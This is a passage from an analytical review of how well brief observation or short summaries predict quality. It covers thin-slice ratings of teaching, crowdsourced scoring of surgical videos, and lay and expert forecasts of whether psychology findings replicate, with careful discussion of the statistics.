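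Inglis gives an example of students misjudging their own learning. Lara Alcock, his colleague at Loughborough University, designed online recordings in which a lecturer explains a mathematical proof line by line. Students liked them, rating them 25.5 out of 32 on average on a feedback form, and expert reviewers approved an £80,000 grant to make more. In later experiments, though, students remembered less from the recordings than from a textbook version of the proof. Inglis thinks the recordings were too easy to follow, whereas students who read the textbook had to work out their own explanations and learned more by doing so.

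Student evaluations may still measure something worthwhile, such as whether a class was pleasant or made people want to continue with the subject. Test scores are also an incomplete measure of teaching. Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce* plots about 8,000 Massachusetts teachers by their effect on test scores and on attendance, grades and behaviour. Teachers who did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on the other. A judge who failed to spot the teachers who raised test scores most may have noticed something else that was good for the pupils.

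### Children and researchers watch the same clips

In *Who sees the most*, Begrich, Fauth and Kunter (2020) found that half a minute of teaching can reveal something about whether pupils will learn, whereas the results so far suggest that it reveals little beyond whether people will like the teacher. They used films of 23 German primary-school classes, with 431 pupils aged about nine, all doing the same science unit on why things float or sink. The pupils took tests before and after the unit. Begrich and colleagues drew ten seconds at random from each third of a lesson, moving to a later moment if the teacher was out of sight, and showed the resulting 30 seconds to three groups of nine raters: psychology students, pupils aged 13 to 15, and education researchers who had worked on teaching quality for 12 years on average.

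The raters scored whether the teaching made pupils think, how well the teacher managed the class, and how much support the teacher gave. The table shows the share of the difference between classes' final test results that each group's average ratings explained, after allowing for pupils' earlier test results, intelligence and general knowledge of science.

| Raters | Making pupils think | Managing the class | Supporting pupils |
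|---|---|---|---|
| University students | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Pupils aged 13 to 15 | 16% | 15% | 24% |
| Education researchers | 12% | 42% | 13% |

All of these relationships were statistically significant on a one-sided test except the one involving the university students' ratings of support. Begrich and colleagues then analysed the three groups' ratings together to see whether any group had noticed something the others had missed. The researchers' ratings of class management and the pupils' ratings of support each added information. The university students' ratings added nothing to those of the other two groups.

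The pupils' advantage makes sense because a teacher's support matters to them personally, and Begrich and colleagues had predicted it. The researchers' advantage in judging class management was unexpected. Begrich and colleagues had expected expertise to help in judging whether the teaching made pupils think, but the three groups judged this about equally well. Both advantages are uncertain because the study covered only 23 classes. The standard error of the researchers' 42% is 22 percentage points, so their lead over the university students' 24% could easily be chance.

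It is also unclear how far the raters were judging teaching. In earlier work by the same group, ratings from 30-second clips correlated highly with ratings of the teacher's attractiveness and personality. In this experiment, raters who thought a teacher good in one respect usually thought the same teacher good in the others. The correlations between the three aspects were 0.72 to 0.83 among the university students, 0.54 to 0.81 among the education researchers, and 0.28 to 0.67 among trained observers who had watched the full lessons. Begrich and colleagues argue that if the raters had judged only the teacher's personality, neither expertise nor being a pupil should have helped. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on those same uncertain differences between the groups.

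Several features of the design could explain why these raters did better than Strong's judges, though no experiment has separated them. All the classes were covering the same material, which made the clips easier to compare, as matching the music did for the violin clips. The final test covered the unit shown in the clips, not a year's work. The clips came from three parts of the lesson, while Strong's first judges saw only the opening two minutes, and openings may be less revealing, as they were when Carney's judges tried to rate intelligence. Strong's judges also had to put each teacher into one of two groups, whereas Begrich and colleagues averaged nine people's ratings on a scale.

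Other research supports the result for class management. In 2016 the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, published a comparison of five widely used observation instruments. Scores for class management had the strongest and most consistent relationship with teachers' value added. According to Inglis's slides, that correlation was only 0.28 after adjustment for measurement error, and the correlations for other aspects of teaching were 0.13 to 0.22. Hill's observers also found that teachers with high value added tended to run their classes more efficiently. Anyone watching can see interruptions and lost time, but it is much more difficult to see how hard a question makes a nine-year-old think. Begrich and colleagues cite research in which reliable ratings of that quality took at least nine lessons.

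### More time and a short rubric

In *The Underlying Cognitive Processes of Thin Slices Judgments on Teaching Quality*, Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues (2024) asked people who had watched either 30 seconds or ten minutes of teaching how they arrived at their ratings. Those who saw 30 seconds relied mainly on quick associations, tended to comment negatively, and rarely changed their first impression. Those who saw ten minutes also formed quick impressions but reasoned more deliberately, which may have led some of them to revise their opinion. The study was exploratory, and people can report only the thinking they notice. It also did not establish whether the longer deliberation improved the ratings, and the CLASS-trained judges who scored 50% after full lessons are a reason to doubt that it did.

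Observers do better when they have explicit standards to apply, at least in some school systems. In Cincinnati, trained evaluators from outside the school scored lessons against detailed standards, and Education Next's *Evaluating Teacher Effectiveness* reports that their scores reliably predicted pupils' gains. Burgess (2022), in *Characterising Effective Teaching*, describes a study in which teachers rated their colleagues' lessons using a scoring guide. Pupils of higher-rated teachers got better results in GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16. Together, the ratings and teachers' use of class time accounted for about a third of teachers' total contribution to those results.

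Such systems take a lot of time and training, so Strong's team developed a quicker rubric, the Rapid Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness (RATE). Its final version has six items: the lesson's objective, the teacher's delivery of the material, the teacher's questions, the clarity of the explanations, the time pupils spend on the task, and how well pupils seem to understand. Raters score each item on a three-point scale after about four hours of training. In the later tests they watched only the first 20 minutes of one mathematics lesson.

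The team first tried the rubric on six of the seven teachers from the first judging experiment, and a pair of undergraduates classified all six correctly. The next tests used the eight teachers whom the CLASS-trained judges had failed to tell apart, and five pairs of raters each classified six of them correctly. One pair were the same undergraduates, who had no background in education, and three pairs were science teachers, so teaching experience made no visible difference. But the team had revised the rubric partly by dropping items that were not associated with value added among the teachers they had filmed, including these eight, so good results on the same films were to be expected.

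A fairer test used 27 teachers, all but one of them new, who were not selected for especially high or low scores. Three research staff correctly classified 78% of them as above or below the district average, and six science teachers classified 70% correctly. Since 15 of the 27 were above average, calling them all above average would have been 56% accurate. Corrected for that baseline, the scores are 0.50 for the research staff and 0.33 for the science teachers. The correlation between ratings and the teachers' value added that year was 0.40 for the research staff and 0.20 for the science teachers. In a much larger project with four observations per teacher, the correlations for established instruments were 0.09 to 0.27, but the teachers and value-added scores were different. Writing about the pilot version of RATE, Maloney had already objected that Strong gave too little information about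 how he chose the raters to show that the rubric was more accurate than CLASS.

Compared with the first group of judges, RATE's raters had more footage, some training, a list of what to look for, and a partner to discuss their scores with. The extra footage is unlikely to be the main cause, because the CLASS-trained judges had seen even more. Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014) varied how much of a 40-minute secondary-school lesson raters watched before scoring it, and got the most reliable and valid scores from two 20-minute segments shown in random order. They concluded that 20 minutes at a time may be enough.

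Raters agreed more after discussion with their partners, but their scores were no more accurate. Among the research staff who rated the 27 teachers, the reliability of a single rater's score was 0.29 before discussion and 0.66 after. The correlation between their average scores and value added was 0.41 before and 0.40 after.

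## Surgical skill rated from video clips

Trainee surgeons need someone to watch them operate and rate their skill, but experienced surgeons have little time to do this. Filming is easy in keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, where surgeons work through small cuts with a camera inside the patient, and in robotic surgery, where they control the instruments from a console. Researchers have therefore tried paying laypeople to rate the films.

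As with the music juries, the correct answer in these experiments is usually the opinion of experts. But surgeons' opinions have some outside support. *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) reports that in earlier research, when experienced surgeons rated films without knowing who was operating, their ratings correlated with how patients fared.

### How a crowd scores an operation

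Holst and colleagues filmed 12 surgeons, from trainees to senior staff, as they used a robot to sew up the bladder of a live pig. The clips lasted from 2 to 11 minutes. Seven experienced robotic surgeons scored every clip without pay. The researchers also recruited 50 crowd workers per clip through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 75 cents each.

All the raters used the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS). It has five items: how well the surgeon uses both hands, judges depth, avoids wasted movement, controls force and handles the robot. Raters give each item 1 to 5 points, so the total runs from 5 to 25. GOALS is a similar scale for keyhole surgery. Raters can apply both scales to almost any operation because no item depends on what the surgeon is trying to do.

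The researchers also screened the workers. Each worker watched side-by-side videos of two surgeons moving blocks with a robot, chose the better surgeon, and answered a question that checked whether they were paying attention. Of the 600 workers, 487 passed both tests, and only their scores counted. The crowd in such a study is therefore a little better at judging skill than a random group of laypeople, because the screening removes anyone who can't see an obvious difference.

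The crowd's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the surgeons' averages. Crowd workers' scores for the same clip had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which implies a reliability of only about 0.2 for one worker. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of over 0.9 for the average of forty workers. The crowd finished in under five hours, while the surgeons took 14 days.

### Good results on simple tasks

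*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Chen, Holst and colleagues, 2013), the first study of this kind, used a single film of a surgeon stitching with a robot in a practice laboratory. Raters scored the performance from 3 to 15. Ten surgeons gave it 12.11 on average, 501 Mechanical Turk workers 12.21, and 110 Facebook users 12.06. Workers whose comments contained words such as "but" and "although" came closer to the surgeons' scores, perhaps because they had noticed both strengths and faults.

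The averages are very close, but one video can't show whether a crowd can tell good surgeons from bad ones. People who gave every surgeon a score of about 12 would have done just as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the crowd's ability to tell them apart had yet to be tested.

Kowalewski, Comstock and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills for Validation of Basic Laparoscopic Urologic Skills*, compared crowd and surgeon ratings of 24 videos, half showing people moving objects on a pegboard and half showing people stitching. Five surgeons and a crowd scored each video on the GOALS scale and said whether the person should pass. The crowd supplied 1,840 ratings in about 48 hours. In an earlier conference report on this work, Lendvay, Comstock and colleagues (2014) concluded that a large enough crowd of qualified workers could score keyhole surgery skills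 as accurately as faculty experts.

The crowd's average scores agreed with the surgeons' at 0.826 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1. For two sets of scores, alpha is higher than the correlation between them, so the correlation here could be as low as 0.70.

The crowd did better at separating passes from fails, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 96.9%. This means that for a random pair of films, one that the surgeons passed and one that they failed, the crowd would have scored the passed film higher 96.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate is fairly rough because it is based on 24 films, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90.3% to 100%.

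Other early results were similar. White, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, compared 30 crowd workers' ratings with those of three experts, using films of 49 surgeons doing two robotic practice tasks, and obtained alphas of 0.84 and 0.92. Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein*, studied real kidney operations and concluded that crowds might replace or supplement surgeons in rating such operations.

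*Crowdsourcing in health and medical research* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 studies of surgical skill. Sixteen favoured crowdsourced ratings, but the reviewers graded the evidence that these agree with expert ratings as low in quality. A literature search in April 2021 found 32 studies, six of which showed a questionable or non-significant correlation between crowd and expert ratings.

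Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the method. Lee White, Timothy Kowalewski and Thomas Lendvay, who all co-wrote the pig experiment, became shareholders in C-SATS, a company that the University of Washington set up to sell crowd ratings. They state that they collected the data before the company existed. C-SATS was more closely involved in a comparison by Deal and colleagues (2016), also titled *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*. It sponsored the study, and three of the authors were company employees who prepared the films and analysed the data. The crowd's ratings of basic tasks correlated at 0.78 with those of six experts. Lendvay also co-wrote the papers by Chen, Kowalewski and White, so these results are not fully independent of one another.

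A bigger reservation is that, as Holst and colleagues pointed out, the surgeons in their clips ranged from novices to senior staff, and laypeople may easily see differences that large. The published averages give this some support. Among the eight clips that the surgeon raters scored highest, the correlation between their scores and the crowd's is 0.80, compared with 0.95 for all the clips. Eight clips are very few, and any correlation tends to shrink when the performances are more alike, but hospitals often need to compare surgeons of similar skill.

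### Complex operations

Crowds did much worse with one of the hardest keyhole operations, the removal of part of the oesophagus to treat cancer. For *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) cut 64 clips from films of eight such operations, which lasted three and a half hours on average. They took one clip of up to ten minutes from each of the eight phases of each operation. About 31 crowd workers and two specialist surgeons scored each clip on four GOALS items, for a total of 4 to 20. The same two specialists then watched each full operation and scored it on a detailed scale designed for the procedure.

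The crowd's total scores for the clips correlated at 0.19 with the specialists' scores for the full operations (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.79). The specialists' own clip scores correlated at 0.76 with those same full-operation scores (0.12 to 0.95). With only eight operations, both correlations are very uncertain, so the totals alone can't establish that the crowd did worse.

The scores for separate phases give a somewhat firmer comparison because there are 64, although they come from only eight operations. The correlation with the specialists' full-length scores was 0.02 for the crowd's clip scores (−0.23 to 0.26) and 0.45 for the specialists' clip scores (0.23 to 0.63). When Ketel and colleagues ranked the eight operations by clip score, the crowd and the specialists agreed only on which was the worst.

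This comparison favours the specialists, since they are predicting their own later opinion. A surgeon who dislikes a certain way of holding tissue will mark it down in both the clip and the full film. Blood loss is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on anybody's rating. The specialists' clip scores correlated with the patient's blood loss at −0.81. The crowd's correlated at −0.39, which was not significantly different from zero. But neither group's scores were related to how many of these operations the surgical team had done.

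*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023), a Danish study, used films of 15 surgeons removing a prostate on a simulator. Five were novices who had assisted in this operation but had never operated with a robot. Five were experienced with the robot but not with this procedure, and five performed it regularly. The researchers kept only the first five minutes of each of three parts of the operation, some of which lasted up to 43 minutes. The raters were 149 volunteers, with a median age of 65, from an association of patients who help with research. Each rated ten clips.

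After every clip, the volunteers also said whether they would trust this doctor to operate on them with a robot. They said yes for 49% of clips showing novices, 52% showing surgeons new to the procedure, and 52% showing surgeons who did it regularly. Volunteers with a background in health care gave scores slightly further from the experts' than the other volunteers did. The same team also gave the simulated operations to medical students to assess, and stated the result in the title of their paper, *Medical Students Cannot Assess Robotic Surgeons Performing Radical Prostatectomy*.

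On the skill scale, the contrast between laypeople and experts is weaker than Olsen and colleagues suggest. They compared the experts' totals for the whole operation with the laypeople's scores for each part separately, and with only five surgeons in a group, the separate scores give little chance of detecting a difference. Adding up the laypeople's averages for the three parts gives novices 47.5 points, the middle group 48.3 and the most experienced 51.7. These totals are in the right order, though the differences may be due to chance. Even the two experts, who could tell the novices from the most experienced surgeons, couldn't reliably tell either group from the middle one, and one expert gave scores several points lower than the other.

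Olsen and colleagues think crowds succeeded in earlier studies because the tasks were simple and the gap between novices and experts was unrealistically wide. The first reason seems stronger, since the gap in experience was also wide in their own study, where the novices had never operated with a robot. Stacking pegs shows little besides control of the instruments, but in an operation a surgeon must also know where to cut and what to avoid. A layperson doesn't know what the surgeon should be doing at that moment, and may not be able to tell careful work from hesitation. The first five minutes may also have shown too little of the operation, which would explain why the expert raters struggled.

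Videos of some operations seem to contain too little information for anyone to judge the surgeon's skill. Conti, Brubaker and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed Does Not Correlate*, collected 30 videos of trainees breaking up kidney stones with a laser. The camera sits at the tip of the instrument inside the kidney, so viewers never see the surgeon's hands. Five specialists and 487 crowd workers scored the videos. The specialists' agreement on the overall score was below 0.001, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the crowd gave lower scores to more senior trainees. The specialists' scores were too inconsistent to serve as a criterion, so the study can't show whether laypeople judge worse than experts do.

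Laypeople also had trouble going from judging technique to judging the whole operation. In *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance*, Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020) condensed films of 32 operations by trainees and had crowd workers rate both technique and overall performance. The two ratings were almost unrelated (correlations of −0.06 for keyhole surgery and 0.22 for open surgery). For the supervising surgeons, who had been in the operating room, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.59. The supervisors' ratings may have been more consistent partly because they already had a general opinion of the trainee. But the crowd's two ratings can hardly both have been good measures of how well the trainee operated.

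### What experts can learn from a clip

The 0.76 correlation in Ketel's experiment suggests that surgeons can learn much of what they need to rate skill from clips, but the eight clips ran almost ten minutes each, for a total of nearly 80 minutes, more than a third of an average operation. The researchers also chose moments from every phase, such as the point where the surgeon brings in the stapler. A single clip was a weaker guide, with a correlation of 0.45 for separate phases.

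The specialists scored the clips before the full films, so their first ratings may have influenced their second and raised both figures. They also used a simpler scale for the clips, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing less from the effect of the scale.

In *Concordance Between Expert and Nonexpert Ratings of Condensed Video-Based Trainee Operative Performance* (Scully, Deal and colleagues, 2020), thirteen surgeons rated full-length and condensed versions of six common operations on the same four scales. Condensing the videos made no detectable difference on any scale. Nor did it matter whether the surgeon specialised in evaluating trainees (the title's "nonexperts" are surgeons who did not). Six operations are too few to rule out moderate differences. The result also applies only to videos condensed by a fixed procedure, and a random ten minutes might mislead even a surgeon.

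### Why crowd scores bunch together

In Ketel's experiment, the specialists' scores for the 64 clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, while the crowd's ranged only from 12.8 to 15.6. This is partly because people who can't tell whether an operation is going well have good reason to be cautious and pick 3 or 4 out of 5 on every item. Averaging then cancels most of the remaining individual variation, so if few workers can see the differences between clips, every clip gets nearly the same score.

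The specialists' wider range is partly error, since an average of two people keeps much of each person's individual noise. Even so, the crowd's range is suspiciously narrow. Suppose that individual workers disagreed about as much as they did over the pig operations. On Ketel's shorter scale, that would be a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the average of 31 workers would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

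3.2/√31 ≈ 0.57

Sixty-four averages that differed only by chance would then typically cover a range of about 2.6 points, and the crowd's covered 2.8. This rough calculation suggests that the crowd may have barely distinguished the clips, which fits the correlation of 0.02 for separate phases.

The specialists gave the worst clip 7.5, while the crowd gave no clip less than 12.8. This difference doesn't show in the overall averages, which were exactly 14.34 for both groups across all 64 clips. Comparing only those averages, as Chen and colleagues did with their single film, would suggest that the crowd had matched the specialists. A hospital that used the crowd's ratings to find surgeons in need of help would have seen no alarmingly low scores.

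Bunching can be harmful even when the crowd ranks operators well. In the pig experiment, the crowd's average scores ran from 15.1 to 21.5 and the surgeons' from 9.0 to 18.7. With a pass mark of 15, the surgeons would have failed four of the 12 operators and the crowd none, despite the correlation of 0.95. Raising the crowd's pass mark to 18 to correct for its generosity would have failed three of those four and nobody else. A similar adjustment would not have fixed the scores for the oesophagus operations, because the crowd also got the order wrong.

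Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, found that scores from the commercial service C-SATS were bunched closely together. They sent it 70 videos of gallbladder removals and hernia repairs by 48 surgeons. For gallbladder removals, senior trainees and fellows averaged 20.21 out of 25 and practising surgeons 20.25. For hernia repairs, the averages were 20.45 and 20.46. The standard deviation across all participants was under half a point, which would make it very hard to choose a score that marks a surgeon as competent.

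Small differences in these scores were still somewhat informative, because surgeons who had done more of the operations tended to score higher. The correlations were 0.65 for gallbladder operations and 0.54 for hernia operations. Among surgeons with fewer than 50 previous cases, for whom an assessment would be most useful, they were only 0.14 and 0.21 and not significant. The company said that its raters' reliability was above 0.9 but did not disclose the data. Laverty and colleagues had no expert ratings for comparison. The surgeons also chose which films to send in, so the scores may be bunched partly because the operations really were similar in quality.

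### Skilled hands and a missed safety step

Before cutting during gallbladder removal, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to see that only two structures, a duct and an artery, lead into the gallbladder. This view, called the critical view of safety, can be checked on film. It guards against accidentally cutting the main bile duct, which can injure the patient for life. Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, asked whether laypeople could learn to recognise this view.

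The researchers took 160 videos of gallbladder removals from public websites and trimmed each to 60 seconds or less, ending when the surgeon clipped or cut something. Crowd workers watched a tutorial, then rated each clip for general skill, using GOALS, and for how fully the surgeon had achieved the critical view. The researchers divided the clips into four groups by GOALS score and drew ten at random from each. Five expert surgeons rated those 40 clips on both scales.

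On the safety step, the correlation between the crowd's ratings and the experts' was 0.89. These were real operations, and the laypeople had seen at most a minute of each. None of the C-SATS shareholders or employees named above was an author. Unlike in Ketel's task, the workers had learned what to look for, the answer was visible on the screen, and the clips ended just when the surgeon should have completed the step, all of which probably helped. RATE, the short rubric for teaching, also gave its raters specific things to look for.

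General skill was also a poor guide to safety in the clips. The crowd and the experts both gave 16 of the 40 operations at least 15 points on GOALS, which the researchers counted as top technical performance. Only two of these 16 reached the 5 points that counted as a satisfactory critical view. In the other 14, a surgeon with excellent control of the instruments had cut or clipped something without first making sure what it was. The crowd gave the 16 operations an average of 3.8 points for the critical view, and the experts gave them 3.6.

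This is compatible with the correlation between GOALS scores and safety scores (0.77 in the crowd's ratings and 0.71 in the experts'), because a correlation describes only the relative order of the surgeons. The most skillful surgeons came closer to a proper critical view than the clumsy ones did, but most of them still fell short of it. Someone could therefore rank the 40 surgeons fairly well with GOALS alone, but anyone who took a top score to mean that an operation was safe would usually have been wrong.

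The experts gave those 16 operations high GOALS scores too, so medical training doesn't remove the problem if the scale covers only handling. Laverty and colleagues note that GEARS has the same gap. Handling can also mislead raters. *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill* (Kelly, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on films of simulated keyhole surgery, in which playing the same films faster raised the ratings given to the more skilled surgeons.

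The 12.5% figure may not hold for surgery in general. It comes from 16 films that people had chosen to put online, and some surgeons may have shown the critical view before the clip began. The laypeople could check the safety step because the researchers had picked the one minute that should show it, and picking that minute required knowledge of the operation.

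## Research findings judged from a short description

In most of the experiments on music and surgery, a judgement counted as right if it agreed with other people's opinions. Judgements of research findings can be checked more independently, because other scientists can repeat the study. In a typical experiment, people read a brief account of a published study and predict whether a repeat with new data, called a replication, will find the same result. The replication usually counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

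Replication is still an imperfect criterion. A replication with too few participants can miss a real effect, so some people who predicted success may have been right about the effect but wrong about the replication. Forecasters also have an advantage because they know the study has worked once, which isn't true of, say, an AI research idea that nobody has carried out yet.

### A plain description and one line of evidence

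Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 laypeople to judge 27 studies from two large replication projects. The participants were crowd workers, social media users and first-year psychology students, and none had a PhD in psychology or a professional background in social science. For each study, they read a few plain sentences describing its question, method and result. One description said that people who compared themselves with someone highly respected and liked had reported lower well-being afterwards. Participants then predicted whether the study would replicate and rated their confidence.

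Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, according to APS's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. A second group that also saw a line on the strength of the original evidence was right 67% of the time. The line gave the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect, and described it in words such as "moderate evidence".

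Fourteen of the 27 studies had replicated, so a reader who always answered "yes" would have scored 52%. Corrected for that baseline, readers' scores roughly doubled, from 0.15 with the description alone to 0.31 with the added line. Even with that line, they got a third of their answers wrong, partly because they said "yes" too often.

These scores are for single answers, and the participants did better as a group. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, Hoogeveen and colleagues ranked the studies by the participants' average confidence, combining those who had seen the evidence line with those who had not. Nine of the ten studies that participants trusted most had replicated, the exception being the study of well-being. None of the four they trusted least had replicated. They were divided on the other 13, five of which had replicated.

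### How much more researchers see

Researchers had already made forecasts for the same two projects, first in a survey and then in a prediction market, where they traded contracts that paid out only if a study replicated. The final price is the market's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these forecasts with those from two other projects, for a total of 103 findings.

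The two projects that Hoogeveen drew on supplied 45 of these findings. The researchers' average survey answer was on the right side of 50% for 34 of them (76%), and the market price was for 36 (80%). These figures are for pooled forecasts, while the laypeople's 59% is for single answers, so a fairer comparison would use the laypeople's pooled answers. Those were correct for 13 of the 14 studies on which the laypeople mostly agreed. If they had done no better than a coin toss on the other 13, they would have been correct for 72% of all 27 studies.

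That estimate is rough, and it somewhat overstates the laypeople's ability because about half of them had seen the evidence line. The researchers, however, had links to the original papers and the detailed plans for the replications. They probably judged better than the laypeople, but the difference is small considering how much more material they had.

Researchers' predictions of failure were right much more often than their predictions of success. As a group, the researchers surveyed predicted that 22 of the 103 findings would fail to replicate, and 20 did. They expected the other 81 to replicate, but 33 of those failed. On average, they gave a finding a 61% chance of replicating, but only 49% of the findings did.

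This optimism made forecasts less accurate when most studies failed to replicate. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, researchers forecast the results for 40 findings, of which only 15 replicated. The survey was correct for 58% of the findings and the market for 70%, while always answering "no" would have been correct for 62.5%. More recently, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reported that a survey and a market each correctly predicted the outcomes for 18 of 28 classic psychology studies. Always answering "yes" would have been correct for 16.

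### Laypeople with the original text

Experts had to write the plain descriptions in Hoogeveen's experiment. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) instead showed 405 crowd workers the titles, abstracts and methods of 89 studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. They collected about 50 forecasts per study and left out the results sections, partly because these are full of statistical terms.

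The workers' average forecast was above 50% for every study. Treated as yes-or-no answers, the forecasts were therefore right only for the 36 studies (40%) that had replicated, while always answering "no" would have been right for 60%. Besides being too optimistic, the workers did not tend to give higher forecasts to the studies that replicated. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was −0.18, not significantly different from zero.

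The workers made an effort, reporting the number of participants correctly in 92% of their answers and largely agreeing on which sentence of the abstract contained the main finding. But understanding a study seems to have made them trust it. When workers said they clearly understood the abstract, they gave the study an average 74% chance of replicating, compared with 61% when they said they had no idea what it was about. The actual replication rates were 32% and 52%, respectively. The relationship between clarity and failure to replicate was not significant when Wang and colleagues compared whole studies, so clarity may have been a useless cue rather than a misleading one.

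The experiment can't show that the original wording was to blame. Wang and colleagues point out that the researchers' survey had also done badly on this project. Over half of Hoogeveen's participants were psychology students, who may read such material better than the average crowd worker. The format of a published paper may also have made the studies look more trustworthy.

### The cues and who can read them

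Hoogeveen and colleagues think their readers relied mainly on how plausible a finding sounded, which can help because surprising findings are less likely to replicate. Anyone can use this cue if the description is clear, but it isn't always a strong cue. Wang's workers also gave lower forecasts to findings that surprised them, though those findings were not significantly less likely to replicate.

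A large sample makes it less likely that chance produced a study's result, but how large it needs to be depends on the size of the effect and the design of the study. So Wang's workers could copy the sample size without knowing whether it was large enough. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite research in which even experienced researchers expected too much of studies with small samples.

The most informative cue in these studies is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Gordon and colleagues divided the 103 findings at a stricter threshold of 0.005, which other researchers had proposed. About 74% of the findings at or below it replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. These rates imply that someone who predicted replication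 only for findings at or below the threshold would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market and higher than the survey's 66%. Market prices contained some further information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value categories.

Laypeople can't be expected to know that a p-value of 0.04 is much weaker evidence than one of 0.004, particularly when both count as significant. Hoogeveen's added line solved this problem by putting a similar measure into words. Similarly, laypeople could check a safety step in gallbladder surgery once they had learned what to look for. But readers may not have made full use of the line. Their accuracy was 67%, compared with 73% for the simple p-value rule, although the two figures come from different sets of studies and measures of evidence. Readers who found a claim convincing may have paid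 too little attention to a warning that the evidence was weak.

### Discussion among beginners and experienced assessors

Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, directly compared assessors with two levels of training. The assessors judged 100 claims about behaviour during the pandemic, taken from preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of the 29 claims that later received a sufficiently large replication, 19 replicated successfully, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time.

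The 88 beginners were American undergraduates. The 98 experienced assessors were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. They had taken more courses in statistics and research methods and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practice, compared with 6.6 for the beginners. Each assessor first worked alone, giving a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess for how likely a claim was to replicate. They then saw the estimates and reasons of others in their group, discussed the claim, and made a second private estimate.

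Experienced assessors were no more accurate than beginners, although Marcoci and colleagues had predicted they would be. Before discussion, individual beginners classified 68% of the claims correctly and experienced assessors 64%. After discussion, the figures were 69% and 61%. Neither group's estimates correlated significantly with the outcomes.

Beginners changed their estimates more after discussion, by about five percentage points, and became more confident. When the researchers pooled the estimates within each group, the beginners' accuracy rose from 59% to 66% and the experienced assessors' fell from 69% to 64%. The beginners' improvement only brought them to the score they would have got by always answering "yes", because two thirds of the claims were true. They had also become slightly more optimistic, which tends to raise the score when most claims are true.

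The experienced assessors judged more like other researchers than the beginners did, but they were not visibly more accurate. Across all 100 claims, the experienced assessors' final estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the prices in a separate prediction market, compared with 0.35 for the beginners.

One possible reason is that the experienced assessors knew about research methods but were not specialists in the topics, which ranged from jokes during the Italian lockdown to deaths among older Mexicans. But specialists can also do badly. Marcoci and colleagues cite a study in which scientists who averaged about 90 publications each predicted whether five cancer experiments in mice would replicate. None of the five did, and the scientists were right only 30% of the time.

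A forecast based only on the original p-values correctly classified 76% of the 29 COVID-19 claims, more than either group of assessors. Always answering "yes" would have correctly classified just three fewer claims, but the forecast's result agrees with the one from Gordon's larger set.

The table compares these results with the score for always giving whichever of the two answers is correct more often. The scores for Hoogeveen's and Marcoci's human judges are based on single answers, while those for Wang, Gordon and Chandrashekar are based on pooled forecasts, which have an advantage over single answers.

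| Forecasts | Correct | Always the same answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogeveen, laypeople, description only | 59% | 52% | 0.15 |
| Hoogeveen, laypeople, with evidence line | 67% | 52% | 0.31 |
| Wang, laypeople, original text | 40% | 60% | −0.47 |
| Gordon, researchers, survey | 66% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Gordon, researchers, market | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Chandrashekar, survey or market | 64% | 57% | 0.17 |
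| Marcoci, beginners after discussion | 69% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Marcoci, experienced after discussion | 61% | 66% | −0.12 |
| Marcoci, p-values only | 76% | 66% | 0.30 |

### The SCORE project's human and machine forecasts

Marcoci's experiment was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. SCORE also included the retest that failed to replicate Tsay's chamber-music finding. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications, reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that 49% of 164 papers replicated.

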